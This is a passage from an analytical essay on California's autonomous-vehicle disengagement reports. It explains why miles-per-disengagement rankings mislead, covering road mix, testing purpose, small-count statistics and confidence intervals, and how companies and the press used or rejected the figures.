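For the miles that did count, the largest unknown was usually where the cars had driven. Cruise volunteered this information in its 2017 filing, reporting that more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles, about 95%, were within San Francisco. It told the DMV that it had chosen such difficult streets "because by doing so we get better faster," a line that Consumer Watchdog quoted.

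Cruise reported 105 disengagements that year, or one every 1,254 miles. Waymo reported 63 in its 352,545 miles, or one every 5,596, which made it look about four and a half times better. Waymo's California operations at the time centred on the suburbs of Silicon Valley. Location could explain the entire gap if disengagements were that much more likely per mile in San Francisco than on Waymo's routes. This is quite possible, given the cyclists, double-parked vans and crowded crossings on so many of the city's blocks, but neither filing contained the data to check it.

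Cruise's rate also depended on things other than location. Bigelow calculated from the filing that the company had one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the reporting year and one every 5,224 miles in the last three. The later figure rests on just 12 events, but a thirteenfold change in a year spent almost entirely in one city suggests that the software improved a good deal, or that Cruise changed when its drivers took over or which takeovers it reported. The annual average does not show this change. In the final quarter, Cruise's rate was close to Waymo's for the full year, even though Cruise was driving on harder streets.

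Waymo later expanded in San Francisco, and its disengagement rate got worse. Crowe (2021) reported in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* that Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in the year to November 2020, the best figure in the state. The market research firm IDTechEx put Waymo's 2021 figure at about 8,000 miles.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's autonomous test miles in California | about 630,000 | about 2.3 million |
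| Miles per disengagement | 29,945 | about 8,000 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.033 | about 0.125 |
| Disengagements implied by these figures | 21 | about 290 |

According to Templeton, Waymo's stated reason was its move to a new vehicle platform based on the Jaguar I-PACE. The company did bring its fifth-generation system to San Francisco on that car in 2021, and Waymo (2021) reported expanding testing in the city and enlarging its Jaguar fleet that year. IDTechEx speculated instead that San Francisco's dense traffic and many cyclists and pedestrians were to blame. Templeton thought both the car and the city might have contributed. He noted that because Waymo had changed them together, nobody could use the filings to measure how much harder San Francisco was than Silicon Valley.

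The extra mileage does not explain the change by itself. Waymo more than tripled its California driving between 2017 and 2018, yet Waymo (2019) reported that its disengagement rate halved. Driving in San Francisco does not seem to produce a high rate for every company either. Cruise, which had tested there for years, reported about 40,000 miles per disengagement for 2021, though it may have counted differently. Most likely, Waymo's rate worsened because its cars were new to difficult streets, and a company with a system already tuned to those streets could do much better on them.

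The form listed miles and disengagements by vehicle identification number, so a reader could have compared Waymo's Jaguars with its older minivans. But if the Jaguars did most of the San Francisco driving, the comparison would not have separated the effect of the car from the effect of the city.

By Templeton's account, a third company, AutoX, went from about 20,000 to 50,000 miles per disengagement in the same year. It drove far fewer miles than Waymo and none in downtown San Francisco. Ranking the companies by miles per disengagement puts AutoX six times ahead of Waymo, which is hard to take seriously as a comparison of their systems.

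### Regression tests and the search for failures

Even on the same street, the disengagement rate depends on why the car is being tested. After changing the software, engineers often run regression tests, which repeat situations the car has already handled to check that the change has not broken anything. If all goes well, these tests add miles and few disengagements. Engineers who are looking for new failures instead send the car back to a junction it failed to handle the week before, perhaps twenty times in an afternoon. They may record a disengagement on every pass and still consider the testing successful.

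Bosch's 2017 filing came from the second kind of testing. It listed 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles, or one every 2.4 miles. Bosch told Bigelow that its three cars in California were testing only systems with no near-term launch planned, and that its engineers were focusing on unusual and difficult situations. "The goal of these tests is not to complete an endurance run," the company said. Bosch had an obvious reason to explain away a bad number, but the low mileage for three cars over a year supports its explanation.

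*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that testing a fully developed system is likely to give a different disengagement rate from testing a newly developed component. A company may do both in one year. If it tests a new way of detecting cyclists in the spring and runs its finished software around a familiar loop in the autumn, its filing combines the results.

The purpose of testing also affected the industry's overall figure. Companies reported 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles for 2017, or one every 220 miles. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz together accounted for 62% of the disengagements but only 0.5% of the miles. Mercedes-Benz alone reported 842 disengagements in 1,088 miles. Without the two companies, the figure would have been one every 584 miles. The statewide average was therefore a poor measure of how ready the technology was for the public, because it largely reflected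 two small test programmes, at least one of which was intended to find problems.

### How the better system can rank lower

These differences can reverse a comparison even when every company counts disengagements the same way. Suppose system A disengages once per 20,000 freeway miles and once per 1,000 city miles. System B disengages half as often on both, so it is better on both kinds of road. Each drives 100,000 miles, but A does 90% of its driving on freeways and B does 90% in the city.

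| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement on freeways | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Miles per disengagement in the city | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Freeway miles driven | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City miles driven | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected freeway disengagements | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected city disengagements | 10 | 45 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 6,897 | 2,210 |

A appears three times better than B, although it is half as good on every road. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because the overall rate is a weighted average:

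overall rate = (freeway share × freeway rate) + (city share × city rate)

A company chooses its share of city driving when it plans its routes. City driving in this example is twenty times as demanding as freeway driving, so that share largely determines the result. The reversal can also happen with less lopsided routes. If 10% of A's driving is in the city, B falls behind once its own city share passes about 25%.

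To correct for this, we can apply each system's rate on each type of road to the same mix of miles, say 50,000 on freeways and 50,000 in the city. A would then have 2.5 disengagements on freeways and 50 in the city, or one every 1,905 miles. B would have 1.25 and 25, or one every 3,810. B now scores twice as well as A, and would with any common mix, because its disengagement rate is half of A's on both types of road. If one system were better on freeways and the other in the city, the result would depend on the mix, and the sensible choice would be the mix of roads on which people will use the cars.

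The correction requires the miles driven on each type of road, but companies had to report road type on the California DMV form only for disengagements. If A and B had each driven four times as far in this example, or 400,000 miles, A's filing would have listed 18 freeway and 40 street disengagements, and B's would have listed one freeway and 180 street disengagements. B would have had half as many disengagements per street mile as A but driven nine times as many street miles, so a reader of the filings would naturally conclude that B struggled in cities.

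Waymo's report for 2016 placed 112 of its 124 disengagements on streets and none on interstates or freeways. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* took this to mean that the cars "did well" on freeways. But Fortune (2017) noted that Waymo was testing in urban and suburban areas and not on highways. Having no disengagements would have been a good sign over 200,000 freeway miles but would have meant very little over 200, and the filing did not show which figure was closer to the truth.

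Mileage by road type would have allowed a better but still rough comparison, because the form's "street" category covered both quiet suburban roads and downtown junctions with trams. Companies could mention rain or construction when it caused a disengagement, but they did not report how many miles they had driven in rain or past construction without one. Differences in how much each company drove in these conditions could also skew the comparison.

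### A proposal to record place and time

California's disengagement form asked for each vehicle's annual mileage, but the public filings lacked hours and locations. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020), Paz, Lai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego proposed recording where and when each intervention happened. They also complained that a reader of the filings could not tell whether five disengagements had occurred over 10 miles or 10,000. That was too harsh about mileage, but the complaint is fairer for hours and locations.

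Two proposed measures are the mean distance and the mean time between interventions. Each divides the total distance or time driven in autonomous mode by the number of times a human took over. A system that needs help once every 100 hours covers 6,000 miles between interventions on a freeway at 60 miles an hour, but only 1,200 miles in a city at 12 miles an hour. Measuring by distance makes it look five times worse in the city, even though it needs help equally often per hour in both places. Neither measure is right for every purpose, but when they give very different results, readers can tell that the roads were different.

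Paz and colleagues also measured how far and how long the human drove after each takeover, which indicates how much help the car needed. They sorted roads into four types: freeways, regular roads, private or development roads, and "dynamic" roads without marked lanes, such as alleys and pedestrian walkways. They drew intervention maps by dividing an area into small squares and shading each by the number of takeovers there.

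The test used a small electric vehicle that delivered mail around the San Diego campus in the summer and autumn of 2019. It made 53 round trips on two routes and covered 89.9 kilometres in autonomous mode over 6.9 hours. A logging device recorded its position, its speed and whether autonomous mode was on. The same safety driver made every intervention, so differences between drivers could not explain the results.

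| | Autonomous distance per intervention | Autonomous time per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 414 metres | 114 seconds |
| Autumn 2019 | 283 metres | 84 seconds |
| Both | 380 metres | 106 seconds |

On average, the driver then drove for 23 metres, or about 12 seconds, before handing back control. The distance between interventions fell by almost a third in the autumn, which Paz and colleagues attributed to returning students filling the paths. A yearly filing would have shown only the combined average. A reader who compared the two seasons without knowing about the students might have thought the software had got worse.

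The two routes had similar lengths, 1,903 and 1,588 metres, but dynamic roads made up 22% of the first and 58% of the second. On the maps, interventions clustered at junctions, at construction sites and in areas shared with pedestrians. On one walkway, the vehicle had to pass between metal bollards with about 11 centimetres to spare on each side, and the driver often took over. A team that knows this can move the route or improve the steering, but it could not have located the problem from an average of 380 metres.

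The trial was too small to show that the method works for comparing companies. It had one vehicle, no freeway driving and no second system to compare. Paz and colleagues also published their rates by season, not by road type, so they did not make the correction their road categories allow. Their maps scale each square by the highest count on the map, without dividing by how often the vehicle passed through. Every trip began and ended at the mailing centre, so squares near it would collect more interventions even if they were no harder to drive.

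The vehicle's logging device had recorded every pass, which was enough to calculate autonomous miles and hours for any stretch of road. Commercial test cars recorded at least as much, since companies such as Waymo could reconstruct a takeover in simulation from the car's own data. Companies could therefore have broken down their mileage by road type without installing anything new, but the DMV's form had no column for it.

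## What a small number of events can show

Even if every company had counted disengagements the same way and driven the same mix of roads, the leading companies' rates would have been hard to rank because they were based on so few events. Waymo's 2020 rate, the best in the state, came from 21 disengagements.

### Waymo's 21 disengagements

Waymo's cars drove 628,839 autonomous miles in that reporting year, according to Crowe, or 29,945 miles per disengagement. That figure is an accurate record of what happened but a much rougher estimate of how often the system needed help, because luck affects the count. For example, a cyclist who swerved in front of a test car might have swerved a minute later, after the car had gone.

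The usual model for rare events like these is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of an event and that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If λ is the true rate per mile and m is the number of miles, the expected count is μ = λ × m. The probability of exactly k events is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

A fleet with a true rate of one disengagement per 30,000 miles would average 21 disengagements over Waymo's mileage. In about 96% of years, the count would fall between 12 and 30. The same cars with the same software could therefore have produced a headline figure anywhere from 21,000 to 52,000 miles per disengagement.

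In practice the true rate is unknown, so statisticians work backwards from the count. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 21 events or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 21 or more. For k events in m miles, the formulas are

lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2m

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2m

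where χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. Most spreadsheets have a function for it. For 21 events, the limits correspond to expected counts of 13.0 and 32.1. Dividing Waymo's mileage by each gives an interval of roughly 19,600 to 48,400 miles per disengagement. If the model holds, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

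### Why Waymo and AutoX cannot be ordered

AutoX ranks third in the state in Crowe's table of the 2020 filings, with two disengagements in 40,734 miles. The table below adds exact intervals for AutoX and six other companies.

| Company | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 21 | 628,839 | 29,945 | 19,600 to 48,400 |
| Cruise | 27 | 770,049 | 28,520 | 19,600 to 43,300 |
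| AutoX | 2 | 40,734 | 20,367 | 5,600 to 168,000 |
| Pony.ai | 21 | 225,496 | 10,738 | 7,000 to 17,300 |
| Argo AI | 2 | 21,037 | 10,519 | 2,900 to 86,900 |
| WeRide | 2 | 13,014 | 6,507 | 1,800 to 53,700 |
| Zoox | 63 | 102,521 | 1,627 | 1,270 to 2,120 |

The upper end of AutoX's interval is 30 times the lower end, and the interval contains all of Waymo's. One fewer disengagement would have put AutoX first, at 40,734 miles per disengagement, and one more would have lowered its figure to 13,578. Its rank therefore depended on a single decision by a test driver or by whoever reviewed the takeover afterwards.

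Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are indistinguishable, so it is better to test the difference directly. Waymo and AutoX had 23 disengagements between them. If their true rates were equal, each of the 23 would have had a 6.1% chance of being AutoX's, because AutoX drove 6.1% of their combined miles. AutoX would then expect 1.4 disengagements, and it had two. The chance of two or more is

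1 − 0.939^23 − 23 × 0.061 × 0.939^22 ≈ 0.41

Even if the two systems had the same true disengagement rate, AutoX would have looked at least this bad 41% of the time. The same method gives a 95% interval for AutoX's true rate that runs from one sixth of Waymo's to six times Waymo's.

Waymo and Cruise had far more data, but their disengagement rates were still too close to tell apart. If the rates were equal, Waymo would have had 21.6 of their 48 combined disengagements on average, and it had 21. Two fewer disengagements in Cruise's 770,049 miles would have put Cruise ahead. WeRide drove less than a quarter as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, but it had only two disengagements. If its rate were equal to Waymo's, a result at least that bad would occur about 8% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the conventional 5% threshold.

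Some differences were too large to be plausibly explained by luck. Pony.ai had as many disengagements as Waymo in about a third of the miles, and if their underlying rates were equal, the chance of that would be about one in 1,100. Zoox's rate was clearly worse than both. If we assume, generously, that the companies counted disengagements the same way and drove on similar roads, the 2020 filings are enough to rank Waymo and Cruise ahead of Pony.ai, and Pony.ai ahead of Zoox, but not to place AutoX, Argo AI or WeRide with any confidence.

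### When a company reports none

A company with no disengagements has no miles-per-disengagement figure, but its true disengagement rate may still be above zero. The Poisson model gives an upper bound on that rate. If the expected count is μ, the probability of no events is e^(−μ), which drops to 5% when μ is about 3.0. A company that drives m miles without a disengagement can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than about 3/m per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

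By this rule, Cruise's roughly 6,400 driverless miles without a disengagement in 2021 are compatible with any disengagement rate from zero to one every 2,100 miles.

In a blog post quoted by Crowe, Cruise said it had averaged more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2020 and had no disengagements in the last three months, which it called a tenfold improvement on the same period a year before. If Cruise drove a quarter of its annual miles in those months, or about 192,500, the upper bound on its disengagement rate is one every 64,000 miles, which is about five times as many miles per disengagement as it averaged in 2019. The true improvement may have been tenfold or more, but a count of zero over that distance is not enough to establish it.

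Still, the quarter without disengagements was probably not just luck. At Cruise's average rate for the year, almost seven disengagements would be expected in three months, and the chance of having none is about 0.1%. Either the cars had improved or Cruise had begun to count differently. The table's interval of 19,600 to 43,300 miles per disengagement excludes the figure of more than 60,000 that Cruise gave for half of the same year, because the interval describes an average over twelve months in which the rate was changing.

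### Events that come in clusters

Disengagements also break the model's other assumption, that each event is independent of the rest. A bad software release can cause the same disengagement in every car that has it until engineers replace it. New roadworks on a regular route can cause a disengagement on every pass. Differences between drivers can also affect the count. Waymo used 153 cars and 268 drivers to cover 1.45 million miles in California in 2019, VentureBeat reported, and those miles produced about 110 disengagements. That is fewer than one for every two drivers, so a handful of unusually cautious people could have shifted the total noticeably. The filings identified the cars but not the drivers.

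The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but clustering makes the variance larger. A common correction, described in *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (2026), is to model the variance as φ times the mean and estimate φ from how much the actual counts differ from the fitted ones. Standard errors then grow by a factor of the square root of φ. For example, 21 disengagements carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones if φ is 2.

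Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimated φ at 2.03 for Waymo, using monthly disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. If that value still applied in 2020, Waymo's interval widens from 19,600–48,400 to roughly 16,000–55,000 miles per disengagement.

### Change within a company, 2017 to 2019

If the disengagement rate changes during the year, a model of it has to allow for that change. From December 2017, the filings gave the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used those dates to study how rates changed at Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox over two years. The data covered 479 disengagements and 482 cars.

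They used a non-homogeneous Poisson process, which is a Poisson model with a rate that can vary over time. For car i on day t,

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is how many thousand miles the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles at that time. Because companies reported mileage by month, Hong and colleagues spread each month's miles evenly over its days. For λ₀(t), they tried three standard curves from software reliability, a field in which engineers track how failures thin out as they fix bugs. They also fitted a flexible curve made of splines, which are short pieces joined smoothly, to check whether the standard shapes were adequate.

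Pan and colleagues later reanalysed the same data with a simpler model, in which each company's rate changes by a constant percentage every month, and widened the standard errors to allow for clustering. The table combines the two analyses. The intervals for monthly change are calculated from the slopes and standard errors that Pan and colleagues published.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | φ (Pan and colleagues) | Monthly change in rate, with 95% interval |
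|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | 2.03 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | about 0.2 to 0.05 | 1.09 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony.ai | 43 | 190,871 | about 10 to 0.1 | 2.99 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | about 0.6 throughout | 1.12 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

The evidence of a fall is strongest for Cruise. Its 2019 filing separately supports this, since 43 of its 68 disengagements that year came in the first six months, according to The Verge Today. Waymo's fall is less certain. The evidence is borderline without the correction for clustering, and with the correction the data are compatible with no change. Pan and colleagues concluded that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

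There is good evidence that Pony.ai's disengagement rate fell, but little basis for saying by how much. The rate appeared to improve a hundredfold, but all of the company's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that were driving about ten miles a day. Hong and colleagues' uncertainty band for the company was therefore very wide.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars had persistently higher rates than others in the same fleet, and found almost no sign of it. This can be consistent with the clustering that Pan and colleagues found for Waymo and Pony.ai, because a faulty release that goes to the whole fleet makes one month worse than the next without making any car worse than the others. Pan and colleagues suggested clustered months, changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes. The filings omit the vehicle's model and speed and the kind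 of driving behind each month's miles, so no one can tell from them which explanation is right.

### More miles and the wrong answer

All these intervals measure precision, meaning how much a rate might vary by chance. They do not account for a company counting the wrong events, and more driving makes that problem harder to notice.

Suppose a company's cars need help once every 10,000 miles, but the company reports only half of those takeovers. After 100,000 miles, it would typically have reported five, which gives a 95% interval of 8,600 to 61,600 miles per disengagement. That interval is almost too wide to be useful, though it contains the true figure. After 10 million miles, the company would have reported about 500, and the interval would narrow to 18,300 to 21,900 miles. The estimate would then look very precise, but it would still be about twice the true figure.

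Apple's first report listed 76,557 events before the company narrowed its counting rule. Under a Poisson model, that many events would fix the rate to within 1%, making it one of the most precise figures any company filed. But the rate applied only to events counted under the earlier rule.

Even when a change in the rate is certainly real, its cause may not be identifiable. Waymo reported 292 disengagements for 2021, according to TechYes, and Inside Autonomous Vehicles put its mileage that year at more than 2.3 million. At its 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements. The gap is too large to be chance, but no test on the two totals can show how much of it came from Waymo's new vehicle and how much from its expansion in San Francisco. A year earlier, when its rate was the best in the state, Waymo had argued, in remarks that Crowe quoted, that its testing covered different vehicles,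 software, environments and objectives, so a single year's rate could not predict real-world performance.

### Frequent takeovers and rare deaths

Disengagements had one statistical advantage, which was their large number. The events that matter most to the public are far rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety using only evidence from driving.

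"Driving to Safety" begins with the most favourable case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three, since 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

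A real fleet will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate its death rate to within 20%. Estimating the rate of any type of event that precisely takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 events. A fleet would drive about 2.9 million miles before recording 96 disengagements at Waymo's 2020 rate, and 8.8 billion miles before recording 96 deaths at the human rate. Finally, they calculated how many miles a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers would need for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer at all.

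| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND's model and similar models used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for the larger figures in the table, because they assume close to 100 deaths each, enough for the normal approximation to work well. Kalra and Paddock used an exact formula for the case with no deaths.

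*Driving to Safety*'s estimate of how long the driving would take is outdated. It assumed 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, about ten times that fleet's weekly distance, and its total had passed 270 million by the end of June. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. It also uses a national average death rate for all vehicles and roads, while Waymo's miles came from five metropolitan areas.

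Crashes of all kinds are frequent enough to compare much sooner than deaths, as Kalra and Paddock expected. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate. Proving a 20% reduction in deaths would still take more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week.

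## How the rates became rankings and what they rewarded

Companies filed their reports by 1 January each year, and the DMV published them together online, usually in February. Reporters and bloggers then divided each company's miles by its disengagements, ranked the companies by these uncertain rates, and wrote headlines about who was ahead.

When California DMV (2019) announced the filings for 2018, it gave the number of reports and the total mileage but no company's rate.

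### Apple's "worst rank" and Baidu's crown

A ranking was already circulating by the time of that announcement on 13 February 2019. The filings had appeared briefly on the DMV's website a few days early, and a blog, The Last Driver License Holder, had copied and sorted some of the figures. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* reproduced the blog's charts and compared Apple's 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles with Waymo's 0.09. It did not mention that Apple had changed its counting rule partway through.

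The article was more careful than its headline: it said Apple might have harder routes, more cautious drivers or less developed software, and warned that companies could take liberties with what they counted. The headline was also wrong if "rank" meant the rate. VentureBeat later put Uber's 2018 figure at 2,608 disengagements per 1,000 miles, three times Apple's. Apple had the highest total number of disengagements, partly because of how far it drove.

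A year later, Baidu replaced Waymo at the top of the ranking and in the headlines. TechNode (2020) wrote that a Chinese company had overtaken Waymo for the first time. The table shows some of the 2019 figures, most of them from a longer list by The Robot Report (2020).

| Company | Autonomous test miles, 2019 | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
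| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 0.094 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.154 |
| Zoox | 67,015 | 42 | 0.627 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| Toyota Research Institute | 1,817 | 2,947 | 1,622 |

Baidu's lead was based on four cars and six disengagements. Three more disengagements would have dropped it to third, behind Waymo and Cruise. If Baidu and Waymo had the same true rate, Baidu would still have done at least this well by chance about 30% of the time. Its miles per disengagement had also risen 88-fold in a year, from 206 to 18,050. The Robot Report noted that this increase had "raised some eyebrows".

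None of this did much to stop the story from spreading. SGGP (2020), reposting a Nikkei Asian Review article, wrote that Baidu had "snatched Google's crown". The South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* reported that one Chinese news site called the disengagement rate "one of the best measurements" of how advanced a company's programme was.

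Waymo ranked first again for 2020, then fell to eighth for 2021. Pandaily's *Chinese Auto Firms Shine in California DMV's Autonomous Driving Reports* listed AutoX, Cruise, Didi and Argo as the top four for 2021. AutoX, Didi and Argo had each reported only one disengagement. A rate based on a single event is so uncertain that the upper end of its exact 95% confidence interval is 220 times the lower end. The list still placed these three companies above Waymo, which had driven more than 2 million miles.

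Some writers read the ranking as a measure of safety. Inside Autonomous Vehicles called the 2021 reports "essentially a sign of how safe these machines are". Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, had already warned that the 2016 filings did not mean Waymo's cars were 8,000 times safer than Bosch's, because each company counted disengagements in its own way. Yet his article opened with an equally shaky figure, one failure about every three hours. That figure spreads the industry's 2,578 disengagements over a year, even though three Bosch cars accounted for more than 1,400 of them.

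Reporters also compared companies with their own earlier results, which seemed safer than comparing them with each other, but chance could still affect these comparisons. Gurman and Welch (2021) wrote that Apple had gone from 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 to 145 in 2020, and that this suggested its technology had improved. It may have, but with 64 disengagements in the first year and 130 in the second, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

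### Companies that used their own rates

The top-ranked companies helped establish this reading. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), published the day the DMV posted the 2016 filings, opened with a chart of the company's disengagement rate falling from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. "Our report shows a marked improvement in our fully self-driving technology," the company wrote. It attributed the drop only to work on its software and hardware.

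Two years later, Waymo (2019) used another chart and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. In the same post, it called for looking beyond disengagements alone and described those in new territory as "actually a good thing" because they reveal problems to fix. These points are reasonable, but together they let Waymo present a fall in the rate as progress while having an explanation ready for any rise.

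In 2017 and 2019, Waymo charted its disengagements over time. In February 2020, it rejected the metric in seven tweets, writing that disengagements did "not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do and that the effect of release timing and geography "invalidates time-series comparisons".

Waymo had just lost first place to Baidu, as the Nikkei article observed, but resentment is unlikely to explain the whole objection. Waymo's own rate had improved again that year, and Google had objected to the requirement in 2014, before any ranking existed. Waymo also said that its finished software was carrying passengers in Phoenix, while its California cars were mostly doing engineering work, including development of a new generation of the system. That is a good reason to distrust the California rate. However, Waymo had already been doing most of its driving outside California in 2017,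 and it still publicised the 2018 figure.

In early 2018, a Cruise spokesperson told Bigelow that the company's rapid improvement was "why we're confident in our ability to safely deploy self-driving cars in 2019". The spokesperson cited the reported rate for November 2017, which was equivalent to one disengagement in the distance from San Francisco to Detroit and back. Cruise did not launch its service in 2019.

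In January 2020, Kyle Vogt wrote that it was "a myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial use. Thirteen months later, Cruise's head of government affairs, Robert Grant, wrote that the company was proud of its improved disengagement rate and cited a "10x improvement" in the last quarter of 2020. Detroit News' *Cruise Posted Most California AV Testing Miles in 2020* (2021) quotes both statements.

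Vogt and Grant could both be right, because a rate can fall as a result of a company's cars improving without showing whether they are good enough to carry the public. The 2018 statement is harder to reconcile with Vogt's because it used the rate as a reason for confidence in a launch date.

### The objections of Cruise, Aurora and Waymo

According to GM Authority, Vogt thought the data was "really great" for showing the public how road testing was going. He objected, however, to the media and others using it to compare companies' technology, or as a proxy (an easily measured substitute) for commercial readiness.

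His main argument was that above a certain level of complexity on the road, even a well-trained and attentive driver finds it nearly impossible not to touch the wheel. If he was right, drivers would keep taking over test cars on crowded San Francisco streets however good the software became, because the driver's nerves caused some of the takeovers. Cruise's later record does not fit this argument well. The company reported no disengagements in the last three months of 2020, although its drivers may have taken over many times for reasons it did not consider reportable.

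As a replacement, Vogt wanted enough data on human drivers and autonomous cars in the same environment for a statistically significant comparison. He promised that Cruise would publish this once its cars were ready to deploy. Claims Journal (2020) reported that he also suggested companies and regulators could learn more from reviewing large amounts of raw video.

After leaving Google's project, Chris Urmson co-founded and ran Aurora, a self-driving company. His *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) divided disengagements into two types. In a reactionary disengagement, the driver takes over because something unsafe might happen or because the car is driving badly. In a policy disengagement, the driver takes over before a situation that the software has not yet learned to handle. Aurora's drivers used to do this before every unprotected left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without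 a green arrow). After engineers taught the car to make these turns, those policy disengagements stopped. Adding the two types together obscures what happened, because reactionary disengagements expose faults, while policy disengagements mostly reflect what a company has chosen not to attempt yet.

A month later, Urmson (2020), in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, called it "misguided" to use the rates as a measuring stick. Aurora's own rate had barely changed, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and he wrote that this was "by design". Its cars were encountering about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile as the year before. A steady rate on much busier streets would suggest better software.

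Still, Aurora had a poor rank to explain, and the figures it preferred had similar weaknesses. Urmson wrote that the company ran more than 735,000 virtual tests a day and that one virtual mile could be worth 1,000 on the open road. Aurora chose those tests, defined what counted as passing and published nothing that would let outsiders check his comparison of virtual and real miles.

The most persuasive objection came from Baidu, which had the least to gain from it because it topped the ranking that year. A Baidu spokesperson told Nikkei that "the ranking is not meaningful". The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu still thought the figures were useful for following one company over time. By then, Waymo disagreed. But the companies largely agreed that the rates could not be used to rank them.

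Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but that others came across "as disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining each disengagement. The companies had complained for years that the numbers lacked context, but much of that context was in their own logs. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggested that they publish detailed summaries of their testing. As of February 2020, no company had done so, according to *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (Hawkins, 2020).

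### Why the disclaimer had little effect

The DMV clearly warned against comparing companies, and its spokesman, Marty Greenstein, gave good reasons in 2020. He said permit holders had different goals and business models, and tested in different ways, locations and conditions. But the warning did not give readers another way to find out who was making progress.

The public had very little other information about the technology. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of it available to the US public. Hardly any other state required comparable reporting. Companies could file voluntary safety assessments with the federal government, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, noted in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that many lacked meaningful technical information and that nobody in government evaluated them.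 Hawkins thought most were "little more than slick marketing materials".

Analysts did publish rankings based on their own judgement. In January 2018, Navigant Research placed General Motors and Cruise first, largely because of their electric cars and their ability to build many of them, with Waymo close behind. Bosch and Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, came third, yet Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had two of the worst rates in the California filings for the same period. Readers could calculate the California rates themselves, but they had to take Navigant's ranking on trust.

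The California numbers also looked as if they shared a unit, although some companies counted takeovers as disengagements that others treated as routine. "Miles per disengagement" resembles miles per gallon, which a laboratory measures the same way for every car, and readers could not tell from a figure such as 13,219 that the definitions differed. Waymo added to the impression of precision by giving its rate to three decimal places and its mileage per disengagement to the nearest mile.

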